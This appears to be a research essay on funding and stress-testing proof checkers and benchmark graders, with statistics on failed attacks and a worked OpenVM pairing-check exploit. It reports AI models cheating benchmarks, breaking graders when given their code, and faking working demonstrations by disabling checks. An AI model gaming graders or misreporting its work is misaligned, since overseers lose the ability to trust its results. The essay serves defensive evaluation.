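Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws before anyone updated the ledger. In the same month, Microsoft's "Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports" listed 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs (official identifiers for vulnerabilities). If each fix resolves one report, developers had fixed about 64% of the reported bugs. Fifty-nine reports are much easier to handle than five thousand, so the higher rate doesn't show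 that Microsoft's reports were better.

A backlog grows whenever a project receives reports of flaws faster than it can repair them. If it receives 20 valid reports a month and can repair five, it will have 180 unrepaired flaws after a year. Doubling the bounty would only add to the backlog by attracting more reports.

The Internet Bug Bounty paused for much the same reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne, which ran the program, announced that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) describes maintainers who could not read reports and fix the flaws quickly enough.

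The pause also ended bounties at other projects. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, had relied on the shared fund since 2016 and had to stop paying rewards, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. A shared fund saves each project from finding its own donors, but if the fund closes, all the projects lose their bounties at once. A reserve covering a year of promised rewards would give each project time to find other money.

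### What other funders offer

Several other funds could support checkers or serve as models for funding them. They differ in how long the money lasts and how much they give.

| Source of money | Amount | Duration | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty | Over $1.5 million in total | 2012 to 2026, now paused | Mostly finding flaws |
| Alpha-Omega | $5 million at launch | Since 2022 | Security work at open-source projects |
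| Sovereign Tech Fund's grant to the R Foundation | $450,000 | – | The programming language R |
| AI for Math Fund | Up to $1 million per project | Up to 24 months | New AI tools for mathematicians |
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | $15 million in money and resources | – | Helping mathematicians assess AI-written research |
| Donors to arXiv | $17.2 million | Three to five years | Running and improving a site for research papers |
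| NSF Tech Labs | $10 million to $50 million a year | Pilot | Independent research organisations |

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, began with money from Microsoft and Google. It suits checkers better than a fund that pays only bounties because it can pay for repairs and security staff.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a government body, supports open-source software through its Sovereign Tech Fund. R Consortium's *What’s Ahead for R Core?* (2026) reports the fund's commitment to R, which statisticians use widely. A proof checker is similar infrastructure. A grant of $450,000 would pay for a little over two engineers for a year at the rate assumed for Lean.

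Philanthropists have put far more into mathematics with AI, but mostly into new work. *Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets Launch $9 million AI for Mathematics Fund* (Low, 2024) gives the AI for Math Fund's original terms. The fund has since announced $18 million in grants, and XTX Markets lists a further $13.5 million for research in mathematics. Grants like these can pay for a new kernel, but two years of funding is a poor fit for maintenance, which lasts as long as people use the software. Gerko's separate $5 million for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, is closer to maintenance, but it supports a new organisation to expand the library, not to test the checker.

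arXiv's funding is a better model. Boboris (2026) says it will cover general operations, technical development and services for researchers as the site becomes an independent non-profit. It comes to between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year, close to the estimated cost of the Lean FRO. However, two of the three donors, Simons Foundation International and XTX Markets, also support Lean. If either lost interest in scientific infrastructure, both arXiv and Lean could suffer.

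The US National Science Foundation (NSF) could provide funding on a larger scale. FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* describes a plan to spend up to $1 billion on independent research organisations, while FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork* describes a programme of $10 million to $50 million a year. The annual figure may be for each organisation, since $1 billion would otherwise last at least 20 years. The priorities include AI, but a proof checker would have to compete for funding with projects in quantum technology and semiconductor manufacturing.

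The $15 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation addresses a related problem. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed $5 million after a backlash from mathematicians. The Simons Foundation (2026) launched the effort to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that it will pay them to evaluate AI-produced results. Nobody has been responsible for this work. In November, Xena noted that nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on OpenAI's October papers. Mathematicians paid to run them would catch wrongly stated theorems, which no kernel repair can do, but somebody else would still have to maintain the kernels.

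### When a company pays for the checker that grades it

Harmonic's model Aristotle uses Lean to verify its answers, and Amazon uses Lean to show that rules for AI agents work as intended. Both companies therefore help pay for a tool that checks their own products. Amazon gives a good reason for supporting an outside organisation instead of developing Lean itself: customers, auditors and regulators find it easier to trust a proof if they can inspect the tools behind it.

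A donor would find it difficult to pay for a proof kernel that accepts invalid proofs, because the code is public and anyone can recheck a proof with the other kernels. Donors have more influence over what the developers work on. A company could fund better tools for its AI agents, for example, and the kernel would then get less attention.

Early knowledge of flaws gives a company another advantage. OpenAI, for example, could learn about soundness bugs through Daniel Selsam's search of Lean's kernel before most of Lean's users knew of them. There is no sign that it misused them, but a less scrupulous company could keep an exploit for itself, or delay reporting it until after a publicity campaign. The Lean FRO plans to keep working with AI teams that have next-generation models. It could require those teams to report every flaw within a day and let the FRO publish it.

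Gifts of model access are also less dependable than money. The company decides which model to offer and can withdraw access at any time. A maintainer can't use the access to hire someone to make repairs, and it may be worth little if a cheaper public model finds the same flaws.

The conflict is more serious for benchmarks, because a company can gain from an unfixed flaw. Gray Swan's tracker showed that some models cheat far more often than others. Blocking a benchmark's exploits would lower scores much more for models that cheat often than for those that rarely do, so their developers would have opposite interests in paying for the repair. In training, developers' interests are closer to everyone else's, because an exploitable grader produces a worse model.

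Philanthropic money isn't always independent of AI companies either. XTX Markets' news page carries a Financial News headline about the firm "striking gold with Anthropic", which suggests it has profited from investing in a company whose proofs Lean checks. Nothing suggests that this has affected Gerko's gifts to Lean, but a conflict-of-interest policy that covered only AI companies wouldn't apply to donors who invest in them.

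Governance can have the same problem. Five of the six people listed on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, have ties to Amazon or Google DeepMind. This matters less for a library than for a checker, because Lean's kernel should still reject a mistaken proof in the library. A committee like this should not decide whether an attack on a benchmark counts as a break, since its members' employers may have models on the leaderboard.

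### Pooled funds, fees and independent control

A pooled fund reduces each donor's influence over decisions. Several companies and foundations pay in, and people who work for none of them decide how to spend the money. Limiting each donor's share also helps. If nobody may supply more than a quarter of the budget, the fund needs at least four donors, but it can lose any one of them and keep at least three-quarters of its income.

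The fund can also use separate money for its most sensitive work. The Next Web (2026) reports that RAISE US, a corporate-funded group that works on retraining people whose jobs AI may replace, has philanthropies pay for its policy lab to keep the lab's advice independent of its corporate sponsors. A checker's owner could similarly have AI companies pay for repairs and computing, and philanthropies or governments pay the people who judge disputed breaks.

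Pooling doesn't solve the original problem, because companies can still let others pay. A membership fee can help if members get something worth having. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up to support shared tools for AI agents, signed up 97 new member companies at its first opportunity, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). If 97 companies each paid $10,000 a year towards a checker, they would raise $970,000 a year. But members usually expect influence in return, and Nalley, who chairs the foundation's governing board, works for Amazon.

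Selling members early warning of flaws would be tempting but harmful. Non-members would stay exposed for longer, and the fund would gain from keeping exploits secret.

Charging for official results is more promising. Anyone could still download a benchmark and run it for free, but a company that wanted an independently supervised score would pay for it. A benchmark owner that scored 40 models a year at $10,000 each would raise $400,000. Maintainers of a proof checker could also charge companies for checking very large proofs, which need expensive computers. The fee must be the same whether the work passes or fails. Even then, an owner who depends on a few regular customers may hesitate to upset them, so a separate organisation should collect the money and choose who does the scoring.

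A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving others to pay, but somebody would need the legal power to collect it, and companies could avoid a levy based on use by building private checkers. Public grants are simpler and spread the cost among taxpayers, and the agencies that award them usually have no models of their own to promote. But grants are slow, so a checker that relied on them would need a reserve fund for emergencies.

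### A sample annual budget

The budget below covers a standing challenge for a proof checker and about 2,000 benchmark tasks. It assumes an engineer costs $200,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, or $125 an hour. The numbers of reports are also assumptions, since no comparable challenge has published its accounts.

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 60 valid flaws at an average of $2,500 | $150,000 |
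| Triage | 400 reports at two hours each | $100,000 |
| Repair | 60 flaws at 40 hours each, including tests and public notices | $300,000 |
| Independent checkers | Part-time pay for two outside maintainers | $100,000 |
| Computing | AI searches and repeated testing | $100,000 |
| Administration | Disputes, legal advice and accounts | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$800,000** |

Prizes take up less than a fifth of the budget, and repair costs twice as much as prizes. A project that advertised $150,000 in prizes without the rest of the budget would invite reports that it could not handle.

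Hardening 2,000 benchmark tasks would cost about $8,800 at $4.42 per task, the higher of the two costs that Zeng and colleagues reported. Repeating this every three months would cost about $35,000 a year, leaving $65,000 of the computing budget for searching the proof checker and for the parts of the hardening process that their figure excludes.

The cost depends most on the number of valid reports. If AI tools doubled both the reports and the valid flaws, prizes, triage and repair would cost $1.1 million instead of $550,000, and the total would rise to $1.35 million. If the repair budget stayed the same, 60 flaws would remain unrepaired at the end of the year.

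The organisers could prevent this by linking prizes to the backlog. The repair team can handle five flaws a month, so once 15 are waiting, it is three months behind. The organisers could then stop paying for new low-severity reports and spend the money on repairs until the team catches up. Each $2,500 prize saved would pay for 20 hours of work, or half an average repair. The organisers should keep paying for the most serious flaws, and announce the rule before the challenge opens so that nobody spends time looking for flaws that no longer earn a prize.

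A challenge for a small proof kernel alone might receive only two or three valid reports a year, so the organisers could offer $20,000 for each and still spend little on prizes. They would carry over the unspent money because a new AI model could uncover several flaws in a week, as happened with Lean in the summer of 2026.

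## What does it show when nobody breaks a checker?

An unbroken record is weaker evidence than it looks. Three hundred failed attacks are compatible with a flaw that one attack in a hundred would find, and an AI system that can easily make a thousand more would probably find it. The record means more if the attackers were skilled, had enough time, could read the checker's code, and found flaws that the organisers had planted. The record goes out of date when somebody changes the checker or a better attacker appears.

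### What failed attacks can rule out

Suppose every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave reasonably plausible, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

After 300 failed attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 1%. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would fail about 5% of the time, so the organisers could have been lucky. A further 1,000 attacks at that rate would include at least one success 99.996% of the time.

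The same arithmetic shows how large a challenge has to be. Suppose a model will make a million attempts during training, and its developers want at least an even chance that none of them fools the grader. The success rate must then be below about 0.7 in a million. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 4.3 million failed attacks, more than four times the number of attempts in training.

The 3/n rule is too pessimistic for very small n, but the exact figures are still high. The hacker-fixer loop labels a benchmark task robust after three failed attacks, which can't rule out an attack success rate of 63%.

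### Real attackers repeat themselves

Someone who submits 30 variations on one bad idea has not made 30 independent attacks, because all of them will probably fail together. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the count. If each person makes m of the n attempts, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's attempts, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If ten people make 30 attempts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.5, their 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1% to about 15%. Organisers can't calculate this correlation from a record that contains only failed attempts, so they must estimate it from earlier challenges. A thousand runs of one AI model with one prompt may provide very little evidence, since every run has the same blind spots.

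Attackers also differ in skill. If 290 of the 300 attempts came from beginners with no real chance, only the ten by experts are informative, and ten failures can't rule out a 26% success rate for experts.

In Anthropic's bounty on its classifiers, none of the 183 people who attacked the prototype found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%. At that rate, five or six of the 339 people in the later public demonstration would have succeeded, and one did. Anthropic had rebuilt the classifiers in between, so the demonstration doesn't test the earlier result directly, but a break was still quite possible even after 183 failures.

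### Estimating how many exploits remain

If a challenge produces some breaks, the organisers can estimate the chance of finding something new from how often attackers repeat one another. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next attempt finds a new class = classes seen exactly once / attempts.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks on a grader succeed, using seven classes of exploit. Four classes appear 20, 9, 5 and 3 times, and the other three appear once each. The chance that the next attack reveals a new class is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so another 1,000 attacks should reveal up to about three new classes.

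We can see why this works by shuffling the 1,000 attacks and setting the last one aside. The chance that its class does not appear among the other 999 is 3 in 1,000, because that is true only of the three one-off exploits.

Organisers can easily spoil the estimate. If they repair each flaw as soon as somebody reports it, as Paradigm does in Spec Hunt, nobody can find the same class twice, so every class looks like a one-off and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if entrants copy each other's published tricks, because one-offs become rare. The organisers need an unrepaired test copy, private submissions and a count of the duplicates they would normally discard. They also have to decide what counts as one class before they see the results, because merging the three one-off exploits into a single class, seen three times, would cut the estimate to zero.

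With no successes at all, the formula gives zero, which is far too optimistic. The 3/n bound is the better guide in that case.

### Does repair use up the supply of flaws?

If a checker contains a fixed number of flaws and maintainers keep repairing them, attackers should eventually run out of flaws to find. Researchers disagreed in the 2000s about whether this happens in ordinary software.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla analysed 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database and found little sign that the rate of discovery falls as software ages. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no significant fall. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis deliberately biased towards a decline gave a half-life of about two and a half years, and the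 data could not exclude a constant rate. If the rate is constant, repairing one flaw barely changes the chance that somebody will find another.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion from more careful records of one system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through the source code to find when each had entered it. Of these, 87 were already there when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws after seven and a half years, which implies that about 42 remained.

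In both studies, the supply of undiscovered flaws shrank slowly at best. Half of the reported original flaws in OpenBSD took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had at first estimated a faster decline than the larger data set supported. New code introduced 53 of the 140 flaws. Neither study could measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so a fall in reports might partly reflect a loss of interest.

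Later data favour depletion. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

AI search has since found flaws that those years of work had missed. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was there for nearly the whole period that Shi and colleagues studied. OpenAI's cost of finding a flaw in Linux fell by more than half between July and October 2026, even though developers were repairing flaws the whole time. The older studies seem to have measured how quickly people ran out of flaws they could find, and a stronger searcher can find more among those that remain.

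A small program may run out of bugs to find. Lean's kernel had a burst of soundness bugs in the summer of 2026, which Breitner remembers as short. The burst may have ended because few flaws were left, or because the people with the strongest models turned to other targets. Records of how much those people searched the kernel after August would help show which explanation is right.

Counting known flaws is a poor substitute for those records. After a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, drew attention to the project, developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low count may only mean that a project puts little effort into looking for flaws. Likewise, a benchmark with no reported exploits may only have had little scrutiny.

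### When several checkers agree

A proof that passes three separately written kernels seems much safer than one that passes a single kernel. If each kernel wrongly accepts 1% of hostile proofs, and the kernels fail independently, all three will accept the same hostile proof only one time in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. More than one version failed on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made mistakes in the same places.

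Even a small overlap in the kernels' mistakes makes the multiplied rate far too low. Suppose one in twenty of each kernel's failures comes from a mistake that all three share. That mistake alone lets through one in 2,000 of the hostile proofs, which is 500 times the multiplied rate. A fourth kernel with the same mistake would let those proofs through too.

Testing also can't establish that failures are independent when they are very rare. By the 3/n rule, it takes three billion tests without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion uses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli drew on work at NASA to argue that this rules out direct testing of the most critical software. They added that engineers can't avoid the problem by multiplying the failure rates of several versions, because no feasible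 experiment could justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

The question matters more now that extra versions are cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing many versions once limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems, and that language models have led people to try it again. Ten kernels written by one model may share more mistakes than ten written by different people, especially if the model learned from the same existing kernel each time.

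Requiring kernels to agree still makes an attack harder. For example, nanoda rejected the misclassified statements that Lean's kernel accepted. Maintainers can measure the benefit by running every known exploit against every kernel and counting how many get past two or more. That count understates the risk from future attacks, because maintainers have already repaired the known flaws and an attacker can design one proof to exploit a different bug in each kernel.

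### How a clean result goes out of date

The simplest reason a checker's clean record can stop applying is that somebody edits the code. In July 2025 zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, examined a proof verifier made by the blockchain company StarkWare. The audit was correct about the version it covered, but about eleven months later a programmer reorganised the code and removed a length check that the audit had relied on, which created a soundness bug. Axiom, the developer of a similar system called OpenVM, found the bug with an AI auditor soon afterwards.

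A checker can also stay the same while the attackers improve. OpenVM runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Around March 2026, zkSecurity had Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 search OpenVM's code for flaws, then repeated the search with Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 as soon as they came out. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the models labelled several findings critical or high severity, but none was exploitable.

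The company then ran its own AI auditing tool, zkao, for more than nine and a half hours. It found a critical soundness bug in a library for pairing checks, a type of calculation that many blockchain systems use to verify proofs and signatures. The full calculation tests whether a number f, raised to an enormous power, equals 1. OpenVM used a shortcut in which the person who wants the claim accepted supplies two more numbers, c and u, and the library tests whether

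f × u = cᵏ,

where k is a fixed exponent. The shortcut is valid only if u belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the library never checked this. An attacker could choose c = 1 and u = 1/f. Both sides would then equal 1 whatever f was, so any false claim would pass. The repair tests whether three components of u are zero.

OpenVM's maintainers confirmed the bug as critical, probably by mid-May. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) shows that the bug's official identifier was reserved on May 15 and that its description was public by June 10. Version 1.6.0 fixes the bug.

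The four failed scans in the first two rounds, one for each model, were too few to show that OpenVM could withstand two generations of AI models. Even if the scans had been independent, they could not have ruled out a success rate of 53%. The successful search also used a different method. Chaliasos and Pham explain that the ordinary agents examined each part of the code separately, while zkao compared the whole implementation with the research papers behind it. Their company sells zkao, so they have an interest in this comparison, but the maintainers' confirmation of the bug doesn't depend on how the two methods compare.

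zkSecurity used another method, generating tests and comparing how systems behaved, and found seven more bugs across OpenVM and two similar systems, SP1 and Pico. These bugs made the systems reject valid work or run programs incorrectly. A record of failed attacks therefore covers only the methods the attackers used.

A mathematical proof of the checker, like the one for con-leche, lasts better because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The maintainers still have to repair the proof whenever they change the program.

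### The bet on a flawed Lean proof

Max and Thomas's $256 bet concerns another kind of clean result, a proof that experts have examined without finding anything wrong. Max wins if, within a year of the bet's publication, a flawed AI-generated proof passes Comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experts on the Lean community's forum. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. Both agree that a win for Max would indicate serious misalignment in the model and an urgent need to harden Lean.

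The bet is still open. Max and Thomas announced it after Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared in July 2026, so the bet's one-year term can't end before late July 2027. Max would not have won with Kumar's proof, because reviewers recognized it as false, or with the Trail of Bits proof, because it needed an extra axiom.

Thomas expects experts to find a small exploit in a short proof easily, but worries about one buried in a very long proof, since a model can write 100 million lines. Programs can do some of the searching, for example by writing every definition in the exported file back out as ordinary Lean code and listing those that produce errors. This would have exposed the bad definition in Kumar's proof. Max doubts that such defences can cover everything, citing Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through the physics of the chip.

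A win for Thomas would be weak evidence that Lean is safe. Max wins only if somebody discovers the flaw, so Thomas would also win if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year. A win for Max would show that such proofs are possible, but not how common they are.

### What to publish with a clean result

When nobody breaks a checker, readers can judge the result only if they know who attacked it and how. Organisers should list what the attackers have found before, such as soundness bugs in other kernels, as evidence of their skill, and name the AI models and tools they used. The number of people who registered is much less useful.

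Effort means the hours entrants worked and the money they spent on computing, including entrants who found nothing. Audit reports already give some of this information. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) lists the components covered in its first phase and states that two consultants worked on them for four weeks. A public challenge could ask entrants for the same information when they register and when they finish.

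Access to a checker's code can change the result completely. Claude Opus 5 never broke the hardened KernelBench graders without seeing their code, but broke them in 81% of attempts when it had the code. Organisers should state whether attackers could read the checker's code, see their scores and try again, and whether its developers had tuned it to already public tests.

Planted flaws show whether the attackers could have found anything. Suppose the organisers hide 20 flaws in a test copy and the attackers find 15, a detection rate of 75%. Suppose also that, before the challenge, the organisers thought there was a 50% chance that the checker had one serious flaw of its own. If that flaw was about as hard to find as the planted ones, the attackers had a 25% chance of missing it. The chance that it exists, given that nobody found it, is

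0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%.

If the attackers had found only 2 of the 20, the chance would still be 47%, and the organisers would have learned almost nothing from the challenge.

With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because the people who invent them think of familiar mistakes. Organisers can also put old bugs back into the test copy, although a model may have read about them. When zkSecurity tested its comparison method, it also reproduced a known soundness bug in a system called RISC0, which showed that the method could find at least one flaw of the most serious kind.

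A learned grader needs further measurements because models will train against it. Wan and colleagues found that every published agreement rate in their survey of robot checkers came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the checker. They recommend searching for false accepts and reporting the results separately. They also recommend scoring the model before and after training with a panel of graders it never trained against, to check how much of its improvement is real. If its score rises by 20 points on the training grader but only 5 on the panel, a quarter of the gain carries over to the panel.

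Organisers should also publish how many reports they received and how many they reviewed fully, because a real break may be among the reports nobody has read. Chaliasos and Pham's team did not have time to study all of zkao's findings in depth, and noticed the critical one on a quick pass. They had also asked a model for a working demonstration of each flaw, but it often made false findings appear to work by disabling checks or replacing parts of the program.

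A useful notice might read: "In November, six people who had broken similar graders, along with two named AI models, tried to break version 3.2 of the grader. They spent 900 hours and $40,000 in model fees, with the full code and unlimited attempts. They found 15 of 20 planted flaws and no others. We reviewed all 212 reports. This result does not cover later versions."
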